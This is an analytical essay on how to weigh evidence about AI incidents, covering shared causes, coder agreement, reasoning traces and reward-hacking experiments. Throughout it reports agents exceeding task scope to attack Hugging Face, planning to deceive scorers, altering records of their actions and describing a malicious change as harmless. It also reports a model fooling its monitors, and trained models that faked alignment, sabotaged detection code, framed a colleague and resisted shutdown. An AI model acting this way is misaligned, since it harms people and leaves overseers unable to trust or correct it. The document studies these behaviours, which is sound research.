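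The most convincing remedy is to look for cases with separate origins. Anthropologists responded to Galton by choosing societies far apart in geography and language, which were less likely to have borrowed from each other. The equivalent for AI incidents would be cases with different developers, training methods and test environments, preferably from before the models could have read about one another's failures. The Hugging Face attack differs from the Irregular breaches in its test environment and most of its circumstances. An incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its tests of Mythos 5 involved a different tester but one of the same models.

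Few incidents have largely separate origins, and none has completely separate ones. The leading developers train their models on much of the same public text with similar methods, and their researchers read the same papers. Looking for incidents with separate origins can reduce dependence a good deal but cannot remove it. Experiments have an advantage because researchers can start fresh groups of agents that have no contact with one another. Researchers still cannot give models from different companies separate histories.

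### When the shared cause is the finding

All these remedies treat dependence as a problem because it makes it harder to generalise beyond the shared cause. But that cause may be the most useful thing in the data for somebody who wants to prevent the next incident.

After discovering its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case of similar or worse severity. The four known serious incidents all came from evaluations that one partner had built. Because they are not independent, they are poor evidence about AI agents in general. Their shared source is good evidence that something about those evaluations mattered, but it doesn't show how much the open internet connection mattered compared with the other features of the exercises, which told models to attack a target and left out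 the usual safeguards. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a startup that top AI companies trusted to evaluate their most advanced models. Irregular was a common point of failure for four competitors with separate staff and models, and apparently none of them noticed this before July. Someone who merged the nine incidents into one to avoid overcounting could easily miss that all four companies depended on the same evaluator.

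Blaming the contractor alone may also be too simple. Anthropic attributed the internet access to a misunderstanding with Irregular. A source told Sabin that the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected the tests to run. The breaches might count as up to four cases for the theory that developers fail to check the environments in which their models run, since each developer had its own chance to check, but the cases would still all involve the same contractor.

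Dependence can also make failures more dangerous. Suppose a developer uses two monitors, each of which misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same action 1% of the time. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both will miss it 5.5% of the time, more than five times the rate the developer would expect if they assumed independence.

An agent and its monitor can also make the same mistake. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. They would have missed it, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation persuaded them too.

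## Whether the records reveal causes and motives

Anthropic's monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning and still misjudged it. Most researchers who code incidents for their causes work from press reports, so they usually have much less evidence.

Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI incident. They designed the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy so that experts could record informed guesses without presenting them as facts. An annotator first identifies the system's goal, which reports nearly always make clear. The annotator then uses general technical knowledge and earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal to infer how the system worked and why it failed. The annotator marks a label "known" if nearly certain of it and "potential" if it is only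 likely.

In one of Pittaras and McGregor's examples, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The reports mentioned that Facebook used neural networks and that Arabic has many dialects. Pittaras and McGregor combined these details with earlier failures of translation software, such as Google Translate's pairing of "he" with "hardworking", and suggested that the training data contained biased patterns and that there was too little of it. Both causes are plausible, but neither was identified by examining Facebook's system.

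Across the first 41 incidents, 48.68% of the labels were "known". This figure also covers goals, so the share for causes was probably lower. Pittaras and McGregor's averages imply about 304 labels, including 49 for goals. If all the goals were known, only about 99 of the other 255 labels (39%) were known.

Inferring causes from earlier incidents can also make a theory look better supported than it is. Annotators who have blamed biased data for several translation failures will be more inclined to blame it for the next one. Anyone who later counts the labels will find a pattern that the annotators partly created. A researcher testing a theory about causes should therefore leave out the "potential" labels, even if that leaves very few cases.

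### How far coders agree

Two people can also read the same report and choose different labels. Paeth and colleagues describe a taxonomy of harms whose designers reduced such disagreement with better definitions and examples. The designers could not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

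kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read the same 100 reports and decide which to flag.

| | Second coder flags it | Second coder does not |
|---|---|---|
| First coder flags it | 30 | 10 |
| First coder does not | 10 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 reports. But each coder flags 40% of the reports, so by chance both would flag 16% (0.4 × 0.4) and both would pass over 36% (0.6 × 0.6), for 52% agreement in total. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

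The same 80% agreement can be worse than chance if the label is rare. If each coder flagged only 10 of the 100 reports, and never the same one, they would still agree on the other 80. Chance agreement would then be 82%, and kappa would be about −0.11.

Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 incidents involving children, and two people separately coded a random sample of 150. Before the two discussed their disagreements, their agreement on the causes of incidents had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67. By convention, this is the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions, and an alpha above 0.80 supports firm ones. Kappa, a similar measure, was 0.58 for the "worst-case" flag, which was used when a report did not establish whether the harm had fully occurred.

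The low alpha matters most for the finding that the main cause was human, organisational or deployment failure in 779 incidents and the model's own behaviour in 196. Jiao and colleagues call findings of this kind provisional. The contrast may be more reliable than the alpha suggests, because coders found it especially hard to decide whether a system had violated the norms of its setting or broken a rule, and both categories belong to the group of 779. Confusing them would change the figures within the group but not its total.

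Even if the coders agreed closely, their labels could be wrong. Of the 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, where a language model writes the summaries from press coverage. If the model got a cause wrong, two coders who relied on its summary could agree on the same wrong cause. Jiao and colleagues excluded reports with too little detail to code, then assigned a main failure to every remaining incident. They left the harm to individuals blank in 112 incidents where the reports did not support a label. Allowing blanks for causes too would have shown how often the reports did not support a cause label.

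### Mistakes, vague instructions and unintended goals

Even a complete record of what an agent did may not show whether it was misaligned. Suppose a hotel chain tells an agent to clear its backlog of complaints by Friday, and the agent closes 400 complaints without answering them. At least three explanations fit:

- **A mistake.** The agent wrongly believed that staff had already replied to the customers.
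- **A badly specified task.** The agent knew that nobody had replied, but took "clear the backlog" to mean closing the complaints.
- **An unintended goal.** The agent understood that the manager wanted the customers to get answers, but its training had left it pursuing a short queue regardless.

The chain could test these explanations by running the agent again with better information, a clearer instruction, or both.

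| Explanation | Show the agent that nobody has replied | Tell it to answer every complaint | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Behaviour stops | Continues | Stops |
| Badly specified task | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Unintended goal | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Real results would be less clear, because agents vary from run to run and more than one explanation may apply. An agent with an unintended goal might also behave well if it recognised that it was being tested.

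People disagree about which of these to call misalignment. If the word means any unwanted behaviour, it applies to all three, but it doesn't explain them beyond restating that people disliked the result. A narrower definition that excludes failures from lack of information includes the unintended goal but not the mistake.

The badly specified task is harder to classify. Most people would realise that a complaint needs an answer, but the agent may not have been able to work this out. To check, the chain could ask the same model, in a fresh session, what a manager who gave that instruction would want. If the model reliably mentioned answering the customers, the agent probably knew this and failed to act on it, which looks more like misalignment. If it didn't, the failure was mostly due to the instruction.

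There is good evidence that the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face did not honestly misunderstand what the task allowed. The instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that they were going beyond this limit, and found none that had concluded that the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." They searched only 10 to 30 transcripts, so some of the other attackers may have been confused.

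### Reasoning traces as evidence of motive

The agent wrote the sentence in its reasoning trace while deciding what to do, and no user had asked a leading question. This gives the sentence an advantage as evidence over the Replit agent's confession. On a hard task, a model also uses its trace to work out its next step, so the text can affect what it does.

The July agents seem to have written fairly openly. They planned in their traces how to deceive the scorer, although a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read those plans. Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that had tried to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of this.

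Other research shows that a trace can leave out something that influenced the model's answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

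Suppose a model mentions an influence in 25% of cases where it mattered and in 1% of cases where it did not (the 1% is an invented figure). Finding a mention in the trace multiplies the odds that the influence mattered by 25. Finding none multiplies them by 0.75 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.76, which lowers them only slightly. A stated motive can therefore be strong evidence, but a trace without a bad motive is weak evidence that the model had none.

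The hints in that experiment were mostly easy to use without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) describes a follow-up with more complicated hints. When a model had to reason through several steps to use a hint, it nearly always wrote those steps in its trace.

Traces are therefore probably better at revealing plans than influences. An agent can hardly break into a company's servers without writing about how to do it, but it may follow other agents without mentioning that they influenced it. Of the 100 attackers whose motives Wijk and colleagues labelled, 21 wrote about helping their peers, but the number influenced by their peers could be much higher.

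Training can also make traces less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its trace revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped revealing the intention but continued to cheat. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model on its traces. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI tries to avoid such training, but their published report omits some details of how OpenAI trained the main model in the attack, so readers can't judge how well it succeeded.

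An agent may have no single motive for an attack, even when its trace is candid. The 100 attackers received 367 labels in seven categories, or nearly four each on average. Many of these agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. A theory that requires a single motive for the attack may therefore not fit most of the agents.

### The quality of the evidence in the METR and Redwood inquiry

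Wijk and colleagues had much better evidence than outsiders usually get, but it was incomplete. They estimate that their final set of transcripts covered just over 90% of the activity on the main message board. Most transcripts were missing a small part, often because an agent's working environment had reset and erased its recent history. Others ended too early, which made it harder to tell what the agents finally submitted. Some agents had also altered records of their own actions.

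The analysis introduced further errors. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages. It once missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. It also invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators used it to search for agents that had considered alerting a human, it returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Without a check, the count would have been roughly two to three times too high. Nobody checked the motive labels as carefully, so they could contain errors of a similar size.

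Errors that all point in one direction are more worrying. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and had described the change in a way that made it sound harmless. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, which the investigators had review the case, suggested that the first account might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

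The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying. But copies of Sol had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. They also worried that reading the transcripts might have made Sol more likely to side with the other agents.

This affects how much weight to give the finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people. The finding is a reason to doubt Cotra's inference about takeover, but it rests largely on Sol's searches. A sceptic could reasonably want another developer's model to repeat the searches, and people to read a random sample of the same passages. The investigators could then use kappa to measure agreement between the readers and each model. If Sol missed deception that the others found, they would have a rough measure of its bias.

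Readers of the published report can check even less. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to quote 30 passages of reasoning, whereas their private report contained over 100. They paraphrased other passages and were sometimes unsure what an agent had meant. For example, one agent considered keeping a method to itself "to avoid swarm and service patch". This may have meant that people would notice and respond, or only that the software would change.

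Wijk and colleagues think a careful human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but nobody could have read that much material in the six days they had.

### Causes in the organisation and causes in the model

Explanations based on transcripts naturally focus on the agents. Research on earlier disasters suggests that the people who ran the agents may deserve as much attention.

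The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to a common explanation that they had knowingly broken them under pressure. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and each time they and their managers had judged the risk acceptable. Over several years, they came to accept as normal the damage they had once treated as a warning, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. An investigator who studied only the night before the launch would have missed this gradual change.

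Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she describes operators, managers and regulators as controllers who give instructions to the level below and receive information back. An accident can happen even when every component works as designed, if the controllers fail to keep the whole system within safe limits. She investigates an accident by asking what each controller believed, what information was available, and why the decision seemed sensible at the time.

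An investigator could ask many questions about the events before the July attack. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to the software store that OpenAI's agents shared. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused a number of evaluations, and dealt with the flaw that had given agents administrator access. It then replaced the store and restarted testing, but agents could still leave messages in the store with only the permissions they needed to install software.

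An investigator following Leveson would ask whether the people who approved the restart knew about the messages, and whether they thought the repair would stop them. One following Vaughan would ask whether staff had grown used to the agents' unauthorised message boards since May. An investigator could answer both questions from risk assessments, internal messages and interviews about the restart. Wijk and colleagues could not pursue either question because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation and the effectiveness of its safeguards.

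A study's scope can therefore affect which causes it finds. The GMF taxonomy covers only technical failures, so researchers cannot use it to attribute an incident to an organisation. Jiao and colleagues allow for organisational causes but record only the cause most directly involved in the harm. In one of their cases, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a failure of the model's reliability, but they also point out that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the armed response, and that this procedure made the harm severe.

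Either a more accurate detector or a human check might have spared the student, so no evidence could show that the lack of only one of them was the real cause. Evidence could show how much harm each change would prevent. In a hypothetical school where the detector raises 40 false alarms a year, a better model might cut these to 20, while staff who checked the images might stop 36 of the 40. The check would prevent more false alarms there, but a school that already had one would gain more from the better model.

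For misconduct by agents, the most useful evidence would come from varying the model and the organisation separately. Several companies could run the same model under their own safeguards, and one company could run several models under the same safeguards. If one model kept attacking outside systems wherever it ran, and other models did not, the model would be the main explanation. If attacks were common at one company whichever model it used, the company's practices would be the better explanation. Both could matter, so the comparison should include what agents attempt as well as what they succeed in doing.

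To test an organisational explanation, researchers also need cases in which nothing went wrong, because after an accident an investigator can nearly always find a dismissed warning. Suppose OpenAI had restarted evaluations ten times after security problems, with the same limited checks each time, and only one restart had led to an attack. The limited checks might still have been necessary for the attack, but they would not explain why it happened in July and not after the other nine restarts.

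## What documented reward hacking supports about misalignment

Researchers have better comparison cases for reward hacking than for most AI failures, because they can train one copy of a model on tasks with a scoring flaw and another on the same tasks with the flaw fixed. But the theory began with anecdotes, the best known of which involves a boat.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by reinforcement learning. Players are meant to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more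 than human players.

This is one of the clearest single cases, because anyone can read the scoring rule, watch the boat and see how one led to the other. DeepMind (2020) later traced the designers' error to rewards for intermediate steps, which make a task easier to learn but can change which behaviour scores best. Here, circling scored better than finishing. The boat outscored people, so poor steering cannot explain its behaviour.

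The case provides no evidence about disobedience, though, because the agent had only the score to learn from and nobody had told it that it was in a race. But a language model reads its task in plain English, so when it cheats, it may be acting against what it knows the user wants.

In her 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna merged several existing lists of reward hacking examples and asked readers to submit missing ones through a form. She wanted behaviour that satisfied the stated objective without solving the designer's problem, particularly clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions. Because the list contains only failures, it can't show how often flaws lead to hacking. Funny examples were probably also more likely to reach her.

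### When a score can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares a proxy, which is the score that the designers use, with the true reward, which measures what they want. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the reward that policy π earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

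J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. Its owner values cleaning all three rooms of a house equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic.

| Policy | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
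| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1, so this proxy is hackable. If the owner also rewarded the robot for cleaning the bedroom, no switch between policies that each clean a fixed set of rooms would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, even though cleaning the kitchen would still earn no proxy reward.

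The improved proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. It earns 0.9 on the proxy and has a true reward of 1.9. A policy that always cleans only the attic earns 1 on the proxy but has a true reward of only 1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so unless one of those conditions holds, some shift in those frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other.

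Almost every imperfect measure is therefore hackable in this sense. This makes the definition a poor guide to incidents, because a measure can be hackable even if training never finds the bad policy that scores higher.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to how people use the term. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise together. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one example, the proxy is average traffic speed, the true aim is shorter commutes, and the optimised policy does worse than typical human drivers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

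Whether a behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on the baseline. A robot that cleans each of three rooms half the time cleans 1.5 rooms on average. If it learns to clean only the attic, it cleans one room, which is worse and counts as hacking. If it had originally averaged 0.8 rooms, the same behaviour would be an improvement.

People use reward hacking to support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that optimisation exploits flawed measures. A stronger claim is that models that learn to exploit measures in some tasks also do so in new ones. The strongest is that learning to exploit measures makes a model more widely misaligned, so that it deceives or sabotages even when no score is at stake. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

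### Does optimisation exploit flawed measures?

The boat alone shows that reward hacking can happen, and Krakovna's list shows that it happens in many kinds of system. Her examples are also more independent of one another than most recent incidents are. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolved electronic circuit from 2002 that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own. That circuit shares no training data, method or developer with a modern language model, so a resemblance between their failures is better evidence than a resemblance between two chatbots' failures would be.

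To learn how often optimisation exploits flawed measures, researchers had to build such measures themselves and record every result, including those where nothing went wrong. Skalse and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who constructed proxies for nine settings and found that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five. Pan and colleagues chose the settings and the flaws, so the result does not give a rate for AI systems in general, but it shows that optimising a flawed measure does not always lead to hacking.

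In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models in three settings to examine what affects whether harmful misalignment emerges. Another model played the users and rated the answers. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to answers that pleased them but might harm them. One was an aspiring fashion model considering taking up smoking to stay thin. After training, a Llama model encouraged her to start, but gave a stressed new parent sensible advice about alternatives to smoking.

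A model could in principle also earn high ratings from gameable users safely, for example by using a better tone. Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether model size correlated with how much more harmfully a model treated gameable users than other users. Larger models exploited users less when acting as a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84, where −1 would be a perfectly reversed order), but more when acting as a general adviser (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72). Further experiments traced the reversal to features of the settings, such as the model's assigned role and how obvious the prompt made it that a user was gameable.

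Five of the 11 models are different sizes of Qwen1.5, so the 11 together provide less evidence than 11 unrelated models would. The reversal is still a strong warning against generalising from one training environment, because a researcher who had used only the therapist setting would have concluded that larger models are safer.

The main evidence that models exploit flaws in the measures they are trained on now comes from controlled experiments, while anecdotes mainly suggested the idea. Nothing could refute the claim that exploitation happens. The claim that it is the usual result would be refuted if researchers built many measures with flaws that a model could find and exploit for a higher score, and training on most of them still produced the intended behaviour.

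### Do models carry the habit into new tasks?

In 2025 METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which reported how often OpenAI's o3 cheated in METR's evaluations. On RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks, METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30%. On HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks, it found reward hacking in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. METR suggested that the rates differed partly because agents working on RE-Bench could see how the scoring worked.

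Pooling the two sets gives 47 hacks in 1,215 runs, or 3.9%, but this rate matches neither set and would change if METR ran more of one kind of task. The counts are also minimums because they include only the hacks that METR detected.

METR tested o3 after its training was finished, so the results cannot show where the model's reward hacking came from. The model may have learned to hack during training and carried the habit over to METR's tasks, or it may have been good enough at reading code to notice each flaw as it came up. The same uncertainty applies to METR's 44 documented incidents, since outsiders know little about what those models had learned to do in training.

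*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward hacking in longer projects by giving coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. *SpecBench* treats the gap between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained, and they were larger for smaller models.

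The gap between visible and hidden test results probably reflects both cheating and inability. If a program passes all the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, the agent may have written code that satisfies the visible tests and does little else, or it may have made an honest attempt and introduced bugs that appear only when features interact. Weaker programmers would make more such mistakes, so the larger gaps for smaller models fit the second explanation well. Somebody would have to read the code to tell which programs were hacks.

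Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closer to testing the habit itself, because they measured the same model before and after it learned to hack. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download, on coding tasks with exploitable tests. They measured how often it hacked on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. On one set of these tasks, the rate rose from 3% before training to 38% after.

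| Model and tasks | Share of attempts with hacking | Honest success possible? |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on RE-Bench | 30% | Yes |
| o3 on HCAST | 0.7% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b on altered coding problems, before training | 3% | No |
| gpt-oss-20b on altered coding problems, after training | 38% | No |

Hacks are easy to count on impossible tasks because every pass must be a hack. But the 38% figure applies only to such tasks, and agents may have more reason to cheat on them than on solvable ones, as the attack on Hugging Face suggested.

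The model's hacking increased unevenly across tasks. It rose only slightly on impossible tasks drawn from larger software projects and on short written tasks, which the model had already hacked often. This pattern is more consistent with the model having learned techniques for beating a certain kind of test than with it having acquired a general drive for high scores. Such a drive should have raised hacking wherever the model could see how its work would be graded.

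Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of the model to follow a written set of rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation, but these versions still learned to hack coding tasks. In some runs, the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the rules in conversation, and this did not reduce hacking in code either. On the short written tasks, however, the rule-trained models hacked about half as often as the ordinary model, even after both had learned to hack code. Rule-following learned in conversation therefore carried over to coding about as poorly as hacking learned in coding carried over to short written tasks.

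The before-and-after experiment is the main evidence here, and it supports the limited claim that hacking learned on some coding tasks can carry over to similar ones. This claim would be undermined if a model trained for equally long on repaired versions of the same tasks hacked the new ones just as often, because the increase would then come from the extra coding practice. Evidence for a broader habit would have to come from tasks very different from the training tasks.

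### School of Reward Hacks

Two experiments published in 2025 are the main evidence that learning to exploit measures of performance leads to wider misalignment. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues assembled over a thousand examples of an assistant gaming how its answers would be graded on short, harmless tasks. Khursheed and colleagues, who used some of these tasks as a test, give the example of a thank-you note graded by counting phrases such as "grateful".

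Taylor and colleagues trained several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to imitate these answers. As a control, they trained models on ordinary answers to the same requests. The models that had imitated the hacks went on to hack in new settings, and GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to grading. It wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) points out that the training examples had been filtered to contain no harmful behaviour, so GPT-4.1 cannot simply have copied the misconduct from them.

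The control makes it unlikely that the requests themselves, or further training alone, caused the change. But the models only imitated text in which an assistant cheats, which is not reward hacking in the usual sense because they earned no reward and discovered no flaw. This imitation may teach a model something about the kind of author it is supposed to be, and a model that discovers a flaw by trial and error might learn something different.

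### Anthropic's experiment

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they had flaws that let a model pass by cheating. The model had to know about these flaws, so in one version they described them in the prompt, and in the other they first trained the model on invented documents, such as articles and blog posts, that discussed them.

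The model learned to hack, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the coding tasks. It reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

The researchers then repeated the training with one change, a line in the prompt telling the model that hacking was acceptable in this setting. This technique is called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked in over 99% of attempts, but its wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

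This is the most informative result in the experiment because it separates the behaviour from the context in which the model learned it. If a model can have the same practice at cheating and mostly avoid wide misalignment, that practice alone cannot be enough to cause it. The theory therefore has to be narrower, for example that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to hack in a context that marks hacking as wrong.

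A less encouraging explanation for the improvement is that the extra line may have taught the model to misbehave only when that line is present. The evaluations left the line out, so they would have missed the misconduct, which might return when something similar appeared in ordinary use. Researchers can test this by measuring both hacking and other misalignment with and without the line. If both appear with the line and disappear without it, this explanation is right. If the model still hacks without the line but otherwise behaves well, the line changed what the model learned.

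Eshuijs and colleagues point out that the original experiment used a closed model and was published with few details of the training, so outsiders could not repeat it exactly and can draw only limited conclusions from it about other models.

### Replications in 2026

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the experiment with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS on programming problems with deliberate flaws and, for comparison, ran the same training with the flaws removed. They also replaced the original graders, which had often marked gibberish or confusion from small models as misaligned.

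Most runs produced hacking, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. When Golechha and colleagues used the prompt to describe the flaws, the most misaligned models misbehaved in about 4% to 6% of responses, averaged over six tests. When they used invented documents instead, neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack, while the four Olmo runs averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% misbehavior. The larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model. The smaller model's result was less clear because its comparison model had also become slightly more misaligned.

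The highest average, 12.8%, depends heavily on one test. In it, an AI trading assistant learns that its programme will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it has the chance to frame someone. The model framed someone in 65% of attempts, while its average over the other five tests was 2.4%. The report by Jose and Stastny, discussed below, explains the scenario in more detail.

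Golechha and colleagues also tried six versions of the prompt, including some that permitted or encouraged hacking. Misalignment on two of the tests was highest with prompts of this kind, the opposite of what Anthropic's result would predict. But they trained only the smaller Olmo model, once with each version, under settings they later found tended to produce less misalignment. Their experiment therefore fails to confirm Anthropic's result but is not strong evidence against it.

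Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that described the flaws, and trained other copies in a repaired version of the environment, with five runs per condition. Misalignment rose at about the point where a model learned to hack, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. When the prompt called hacking acceptable, the models hacked but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had not learned to hack.

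Khursheed and colleagues found much less misalignment. After gpt-oss-20b learned to reward hack, egregious misalignment stayed near zero, though the model took harmful actions slightly more often in a test of agents under pressure. One of the rule-trained versions also lied more often, but so did models trained on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made exploitable. Without that comparison, a reader might have blamed the lying on reward hacking.

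| Study | Models | Wider misalignment after learning to hack | Effect of calling hacking acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Broad | Fell by 75–90% |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Inconsistent, mostly in two tests | Unclear |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Clear rise | Stayed near the level of models that did not hack |
| Khursheed and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Egregious misalignment near zero | Not tested |

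The studies use different models, tasks, training methods and tests, so comparing the rows cannot show why the results differ. Published results may also overstate how common broad misalignment is, because researchers who teach a model to hack and see no other change have a less striking result to publish.

### Rival explanations and artificial set-ups

Some of the misalignment may come from the invented documents used to teach models about the flaws. Golechha and colleagues found that such documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised misalignment in two of their four models. Jose and Stastny also saw some misalignment from documents alone, mainly in one test. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported no such effect from theirs. A model that learned to hack should therefore be compared with one trained on the same documents and then on repaired tasks. Both replications made that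 comparison and still found cases where hacking added to the misalignment, so the documents do not fully explain it.

Disobedience is another possible explanation. When Golechha and colleagues described the flaws in the prompt, they also told the models not to use them. Training then rewarded the models for breaking an explicit instruction as well as for hacking, and a habit of breaking instructions could easily spread to other situations. But the runs with documents contained no such instruction, and some of them produced more misalignment, so disobedience does not seem necessary for misalignment.

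The tests may exaggerate how far the misalignment spreads. In the trading scenario, the AI gets a larger role and better returns by framing a colleague. A model that has learned to take any shortcut to success might do this without developing any new malice, and the result would then be an extreme example of applying a habit to a new task. Answers to open questions would be better evidence of a wider change, because a bad answer gains the model nothing. In Golechha and colleagues' most misaligned runs, the rate of bad answers to one such set of questions never exceeded about 4%.

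Combined scores can hide this difference. Jose and Stastny average ten measures, and the per-run scores of their ordinary hacking models ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Eight of the ten measures are ratings of the same conversations, and they overlap: one covers anything "concerning" the model did, and another covers anything "disappointing". The same Claude model conducted and rated those conversations. The score is suitable for comparing models trained in different ways, but a score of 0.3 does not mean that a model did something dangerous 30% of the time.

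The best available explanation for the wider misalignment is that ordinary text often connects cheating with dishonesty and other bad conduct, and models pick up this association, so training a model to cheat may strengthen the rest as well. Jose and Stastny tested part of this idea by creating a new association. They trained Llama on about 19,000 invented documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After this model learned to hack, it gave many more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Learning to hack had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents, and the documents alone had little effect.

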